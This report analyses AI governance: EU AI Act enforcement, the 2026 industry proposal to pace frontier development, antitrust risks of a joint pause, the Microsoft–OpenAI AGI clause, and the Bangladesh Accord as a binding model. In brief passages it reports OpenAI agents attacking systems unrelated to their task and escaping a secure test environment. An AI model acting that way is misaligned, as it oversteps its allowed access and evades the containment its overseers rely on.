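The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or refusing such a demand.

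| Clause | White House accord | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Controls that each company designs; no cap on training | Risk limits that each company sets and reports; no cap on training |
| Verification | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Reports to the AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Sanctions | Empty | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
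| Liability | Empty | No rule on compensation; other laws apply |
| Rollback | The company fixes problems that its checks reveal | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall |
| Duration | No end date | No end date; the Act still binds a company that leaves the code |

Neither text provides compensation for victims. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, applies strict liability to defective software, including AI. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

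The European fines may be too small to deter a company in a close race. For a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €900 million. If it sees a one-in-two chance that the Commission will catch and fully punish a breach, the expected cost is €450 million, and a few months' lead over a rival could be worth more. Having to withdraw the model from Europe could cost the developer far more than a fine. If European sales of the model make up a fifth of its turnover, it would lose €6 billion a year. But European hospitals, banks and software firms that rely on the model would also lose it, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

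## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

Two and a half weeks before the White House accord, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. They did not say by how much, and their lawyers had reason under American competition law to stop them from agreeing on the amount among themselves.

### A promise that depends on everyone else

Anthropic had raised the idea in June 2026, four months after dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company wrote that if developers could verify that others had slowed or stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well.

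A conditional promise like this protects the company that makes it from going slowly while a rival races, which is the worst outcome in the payoff table. But if every company makes the same promise and none can check the others, nobody has to act on it. "We expect" also commits Anthropic to less than "we will". Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but left those terms to later discussions. It thought verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

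### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive turned the idea into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

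- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting access to its work, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
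- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are safe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Evaluators who work in the building could detect much more than a yearly audit, since they may notice a training run that never appears in a report. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

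Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators at Anthropic can publish a damning report, but they cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Anthropic could also withdraw their access, as it withdrew its promise to pause.

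### The rivals' answers

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

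Only Altman's promise on evaluators was specific. No company named a limit on training, a date or a penalty. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law so that the companies could discuss such terms. According to Constantin, his position was that governments would have to permit the companies' safety talks but would not have to take part. Parekh described Washington's first response to the plan as a pass, and no waiver followed. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one.

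### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must therefore prove that there was an agreement. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks because its security is weak, it has made no agreement. If OpenAI reads about the delay in the news and decides that it can now slow down too, the two companies are acting in parallel, which is legal. But if their chief executives call each other and each promise a six-week delay, the companies have an agreement, even if nothing is in writing.

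Public statements fall somewhere between these cases. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot proceed on parallel conduct alone and must allege facts that suggest an agreement. Those facts need not include a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all as recipients and proposed restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors adopted them, and the court inferred an agreement because each knew the others had received the same proposal. An essay that invites all of a company's rivals to slow down looks somewhat similar, though an invitation breaks section 1 only if somebody accepts it.

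Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form a promise by competitors not to develop or release products.

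The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others. They stop developing similar models until the danger is under control. The scheme has several versions:

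| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Intermediate; one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Formal agreement | The companies' joint rules | High; a court might condemn it per se |

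The terms that would make a pause credible also increase the legal risk. A written limit, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties make cheating less attractive, but each helps a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. This risk makes restraint less valuable. In the payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each developer than a race, so an expected legal cost above 2 each would leave both better off racing.

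### Safety as a justification

Companies that agreed to pause would argue that they were preventing a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition gives better results. To accept that competition was too dangerous for one profession, judges would have had to rewrite the law.

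Felstead sees some room to argue that frontier AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that followed a failed test and had outside monitoring. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation. A plaintiff who wins receives three times the proven loss (treble damages). Suppose ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year because their chatbot improved more slowly. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million.

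### Legal ways to coordinate

Companies may jointly ask the government to regulate them, because the Supreme Court has long protected such lobbying from antitrust claims. Several other routes offer partial protection.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The department can change its mind later, and the letter does not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. General guidance has the same weaknesses, though it would help companies design their talks. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since held a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

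Developers could also write common safety tests through a standards body. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason if the procedure is fair. A 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that register, but it does not protect the companies taking part. A standard on how to measure a model's hacking skills would carry much less legal risk than one on when everyone must stop training.

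Legislation would go furthest. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The closest thing to a safe harbour there covers sustainability standards.

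### An exemption, or cover for a cartel?

Supporters of an exemption can point to 2023, when companies had none. That year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Companies cannot build that confidence if they may not discuss terms or check on one another.

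However, a slowdown could be profitable. Four companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly could spend less on research and computing power and still collect subscriptions. The company in front would also keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

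Companies have used cooperation on technology in this way before. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as joint research on cleaner cars, and they settled without a trial.

Even Felstead, who wants more room for safety cooperation, opposes a general exemption. A narrow one could let companies share test results and agree on the safeguards a dangerous model needs, while keeping prices and release dates off limits. But a real pause affects release dates, which is a reason to have officials attend the talks and to publish the terms. A waiver for talks without officials would be easier to abuse.

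### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They allege that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want treble damages and an injunction to end the alleged agreement. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

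The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. For confirmation, they cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows Amodei knew coordination might be illegal, and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

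The case is weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed to do. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict output, and "Dario is right" is an opinion. Amodei described coordination on pace as still to come. A slowdown at one company doesn't prove a pact either, since the company may have its own reasons. OpenAI, for example, paused training for a second time in late September after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. Still, several weeks of private work between rivals could have produced a more definite agreement. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand the records.

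News reports up to early December 2026 appear to mention no ruling or settlement, so no judge has yet decided whether the statements amount to an agreement. The suit may discourage cooperation in the meantime, because it shows executives that a friendly public reply to a rival can be cited in a complaint.

### What Anthropic did alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out next steps that required no agreement between companies. It combined proposals for legislation with measures that Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved more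 than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if all other work stopped too, but Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly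 higher.

| Measure | Main assumption | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | The wait applies throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | The wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

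The small effect of the pretraining delay makes sense if research continues, because staff can spend the six weeks using existing models to find better training methods for the postponed run. A waiting period interferes more directly with recursive self-improvement, because it delays the use of each new model to build the next one. These estimates are rough, and Lifland stresses that the results for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. The estimates also measure only time. Better security could prevent a rival from stealing the model, even if the model arrives just three days later.

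Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic lets them see its earlier plans and publish what they find.

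The measures that Anthropic took alone cover fewer of the six clauses than Amodei's proposals for everyone:

| Clause | Anthropic's own measures | Amodei's proposals for all frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Delayed pretraining; 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Safety standards and limits on pace; an initial wait of 60–90 days |
| Verification | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, audits and mandatory tests |
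| Sanctions | Empty | The government can block training, internal use or release |
| Liability | Existing law | Existing law, based on fault |
| Rollback | Empty | The government can stop the internal use of a trained model |
| Duration | At least six weeks for the delay; the wait is an experiment | A government agency can lengthen the wait |

Amodei wants companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which is a narrower duty than strict liability. He adds, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from claims.

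### Can the United States slow down without China?

Amodei rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports talks with China but would keep export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the time American companies can gain for safety work by slowing down equals their lead, however much they slow. For example, if they are nine months ahead and slow to half their normal speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In that time they make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of normal speed, the lead disappears after 12 months, in which they make three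 months' worth of progress, so they again gain nine months.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he estimated that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A domestic slowdown could therefore provide at best the lower end of that range, unless China slows down too. Export controls might slow China, and so might the domestic slowdown itself, to the extent that Chinese developers learn by copying American models.

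Lifland thinks even two years would be far too little. His group believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. In the meantime, the group prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research over Amodei's idea of blocking models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

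The two sides disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a year is enough, the American lead might cover it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is pessimistic about the alternative, the pause that Anthropic suggested in June, which it calls "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic itself warned at the time that earlier verification systems, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build.

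## The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a contract since 2019 that either could enforce in court, unlike any of the companies' pledges to governments. For over six years, important parts of it depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work. In 2025 and 2026 the companies replaced most of those terms with terms tied to dates.

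### The original clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and supplied it with computing power. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this phrase to OpenAI's announcement at the time. The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026).

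OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft would then have no licence to it. In 2023, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that Microsoft had accepted a request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Accounts differ on how much else Microsoft would have lost. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says Microsoft's existing licences would also have ended, while a source cited in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not.

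Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft signed because it was far behind in AI. The clause may also have seemed a small concession to a company that thought AGI was remote. If Microsoft saw a 2% chance each year that AGI would arrive and end a seven-year licence, it would expect about 6.5 years of access. If OpenAI saw a 20% chance, it would expect to provide only about 3.2 years. Both could then think the deal favoured them. With a fixed end date, both companies would have expected the licence to last the same length of time.

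### A definition in dollars

The companies added a second test when they renegotiated in 2023. OpenAI could declare "sufficient AGI" if its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, reportedly between $92 billion and $100 billion. Landymore notes that OpenAI did not have to earn the money before making the declaration.

A profit figure measures something different from "most economically valuable work", though it seems more precise. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and lose money on it. The word "capable" also means that the test requires a forecast. OpenAI was running at a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so the companies could have argued for years over what a new model would earn.

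Microsoft gained from a strict definition of AGI and OpenAI from a loose one, because a declaration of sufficient AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies. By 2025, Sam Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. Its executives had discussed doing so based on a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Even someone who doubts that AGI is near has reason to worry about a contract that lets the other side declare it.

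Microsoft could have sued over a declaration made in bad faith, but the case might have taken years. Microsoft had quicker leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure the for-profit arm and risked losing about $20 billion in funding without it. OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint against Microsoft. The two sides settled, first in a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, as Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* recounts, and then in a binding agreement on 28 October. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had won significant concessions.

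### The October 2025 revision

OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms, under which it could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts or explain who would choose them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would apply.

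The companies also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research did not include model weights and architecture, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those even after the panel verified AGI.

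Microsoft's exclusive rights still lasted until AGI, and so did OpenAI's duty to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. On revenue of $40 billion a year, that share comes to $8 billion, so OpenAI still had a strong reason to want AGI declared early.

The earlier contract had reportedly barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently until 2030. The revision lifted that ban, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". This is closer to a cap on training than anything in the White House accord or the European code. The thresholds probably didn't slow development at first, because they were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The companies didn't publish the figures or a way for OpenAI to check that Microsoft complied.

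Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, which covered the Musk trial. These employees could see much of what Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to see, but they worked for an investor with a commercial interest in the findings.

### The terms now in force

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026, Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models in some forms. It hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that month that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

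Under an amendment to the contract that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but the total is now capped. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although they normally still appear first on Microsoft's cloud.

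| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it; an expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Pre-AGI technology, by most accounts | Through 2032, including later models; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate term published | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
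| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue | Same share, until verified AGI | Same share, through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Allowed; compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

Willison and The Decoder both said the AGI clause was gone. They are right about the licence and the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the research methods or the compute thresholds, so the panel could still have a small role if those October terms survive. The companies appear to have announced no further amendment by early December 2026.

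The relationship continued after exclusivity ended. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft is nevertheless preparing to rely less on OpenAI by developing its own frontier models, as described in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). Its licence runs out in 2032, so it has years to build a replacement. A developer could prepare for the end of a fixed-term limit in much the same way.

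### Why the companies replaced an event with dates

Other industries have had trouble with contracts that depend on vaguely defined events. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column from early 2026, compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors bear losses when a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what their bond covered. Later bonds use triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the US drug regulator approves a medicine by a set date.

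No instrument measures general intelligence in AI the way a gauge measures wind speed. A test score is easy to observe, but a developer can train its model for the test. A panel is more like the drug regulator, but the regulator applies published rules to evidence from trials, while the AGI panel had no public definition to apply. Altman has said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Nadella would look for 10% growth in the world economy as a sign of AGI. A panel would have had to choose between their definitions, so it could not have satisfied both men.

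Linking money to a declaration of AGI also makes the declaration less useful as a warning. If OpenAI had announced AGI in 2025, governments might have wondered whether it had built something dangerous or just wanted to stop paying Microsoft. An agreement that relaxed its limits once safety research succeeded would have the same problem, because those who wanted to race would gain by declaring the research a success.

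A fixed date such as 2032 avoids this argument because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. It also lets investors value the contract, which mattered because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman told CNBC in early 2026 that OpenAI no longer made deals that stopped at AGI, since AGI was a "near-term thing". Both sides had accepted the clause in 2019 because the timing of AGI was uncertain, but that uncertainty became harder for them to accept as AGI came closer.

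Event clauses can still work if the parties limit what depends on them. The October term on research methods did this by adding a final date. A dispute in 2029 over whether AGI had been reached would have affected at most access through 2030, so neither company would have had much reason to spend years in court over it.

But the dates do not achieve what OpenAI wanted from the original clause, which was to keep AGI out of an investor's hands. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. "The rest of humanity" was supposed to benefit from the exclusion but had no part in the negotiations. Two companies can rewrite their contract whenever both agree, as the parties to a treaty can end it by consent. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had told VentureBeat in 2023 to expect a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit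 mission. Instead, the companies negotiated the clause away, and no court ever interpreted it.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also made a public promise tied to an event. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2023, OpenAI still cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

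A credible promise to stop competing with a careful developer and assist it could do more than a pause would. Suppose the developer is six months ahead of OpenAI and wants to spend four months on safety tests. It may skip the tests because it could lose most of its lead. If OpenAI stops competing and lends it researchers, the developer can test for as long as competition from its other rivals allows.

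OpenAI decides whether the condition has been met. It can say that the rival is not value-aligned, that the rival's chance of success is only 40%, or that OpenAI itself is closer. The word "might" means that even a rival with a 60% chance could not insist on help. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", and it appears to have made none.

Almost certainly, nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this unilateral pledge. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but a rival could hardly show that it relied on terms this loose. State attorneys general supervise charities and could act if the nonprofit abandoned its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but the charter lets OpenAI pursue that mission by building AGI itself. Musk got a claim against OpenAI before a jury, but he alleged that the company had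 defrauded him by abandoning its nonprofit roots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). A rival seeking help would have no comparable history with the company.

Keeping the promise could create a legal problem, because an agreement to stop competing with Anthropic and lend it staff could be challenged under the Sherman Act.

| Clause | Microsoft–OpenAI contract | OpenAI's charter promise |
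|---|---|---|
| Limits | Compute thresholds on some of Microsoft's AGI work, if the October 2025 term survives | OpenAI stops competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI |
| Verification | No published way to check the thresholds | Empty |
| Sanctions | Court orders or damages for breach of contract | Empty |
| Liability | No published rule on harm to outsiders | Empty |
| Rollback | None published | Empty |
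| Duration | Licence through 2032; payments through 2030 | No end date |

OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026, the day before it and Microsoft announced the latest amendment to their contract. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that they do not mention stepping aside for another project. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That leaves room for a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to any particular step. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain why the new ones omit stepping aside.

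## The Bangladesh Accord: a binding agreement between brands and unions

In May 2013, competing clothing companies signed a five-year contract with trade unions to make their suppliers' factories in Bangladesh safe. If a company broke the contract, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. Nobody can enforce the AI companies' pledges to governments this way.

The contract was signed after Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013. The collapse killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord, the organisation that now runs the safety programme. Unions had already been seeking a binding agreement. Gap negotiated over one in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor factories itself, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed with two global union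 federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. The number of signatory brands had reached 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

### How the agreement worked

The brands mostly did not own the factories, so they promised to use their power as customers. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each brand had to submit factories making about 65% of its Bangladeshi output to full inspection and repair. Its remaining suppliers received an initial inspection for serious risks, and any that failed also had to undergo full inspection and repair.

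Suppose an inspector found an overloaded column in a factory that supplied three brands. The inspector had two weeks to report it to the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands, and six weeks to publish the report with any repair plan. The three brands then had to require the factory to make the repairs on a binding schedule. If the factory had to close during the repairs, the brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months. If the factory refused to cooperate, each brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

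The chief inspector could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. A steering committee ran the programme, with three seats for brands, three for unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

Repairs to a shared factory benefit every brand that buys there, so each brand has a reason to wait for another to pay. The Accord required every brand to negotiate terms that made repairs "financially feasible" for its main suppliers. A brand could pay higher prices, lend money or fund the work directly. It also had to keep its orders from those suppliers at a similar level for two years, as long as that made commercial sense. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year towards the inspections, depending on how much it produced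 in Bangladesh.

Any dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal the decision to binding arbitration and ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the result. However, the arbitration clause named no governing law, no legal seat and no proper rules. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) warned that if a company refused to take part, there would be no obvious court to compel it.

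### What the inspections achieved

By early 2018, inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards, 83% of which had been repaired, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 100 brands sign 2018 Transition Accord in Bangladesh*. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, similarly counted more than 97,000 hazards eliminated in over 1,600 factories.

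The 83% is the share of hazards fixed, not the share of factories made safe. An average factory had about 66 hazards, so at that rate it would still have 11, which could be as minor as a missing exit sign or as serious as an overloaded column. Anner found substantial delays in completing all the repairs, partly because brands kept adding new factories. He still credits the binding agreement with most of the improvement and contrasts it with voluntary schemes, which place no such obligations on global companies.

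### Two brands before the arbitrators

In 2016 the two union federations charged two brands with failing to make their suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to offer terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. The steering committee investigated both cases but could not decide either. In the second, its three union members found that the charge had merit and its three brand members found that it did not.

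The unions began arbitration against the first brand in July 2016 and against the second in October. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they wanted a ruling that the first brand had broken the agreement, and they wanted the brand to put money for repairs into escrow and pay workers extra for dangerous conditions. They sought similar relief from the second.

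Both brands denied the charges and pointed out defects in the arbitration clause, but they agreed, for these disputes only, to use a standard set of UN arbitration rules. The parties chose The Hague as the legal seat and asked the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body based there, to administer the cases. The unions were fortunate, since a less cooperative company might have spent years arguing that the clause did not work.

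The brands argued that the cases were premature because the committee had never reached the decision that the clause required before an appeal. The tribunal rejected this argument on 4 September 2017. It reasoned that the Accord did not prescribe what a decision had to contain, and that a 21-day limit left no time for a long written judgment. The tribunal found it sufficient that the committee had investigated the charges, discussed them and formally recorded the outcome. If the brands had won this point, the committee's three brand members could have blocked any case by voting together.

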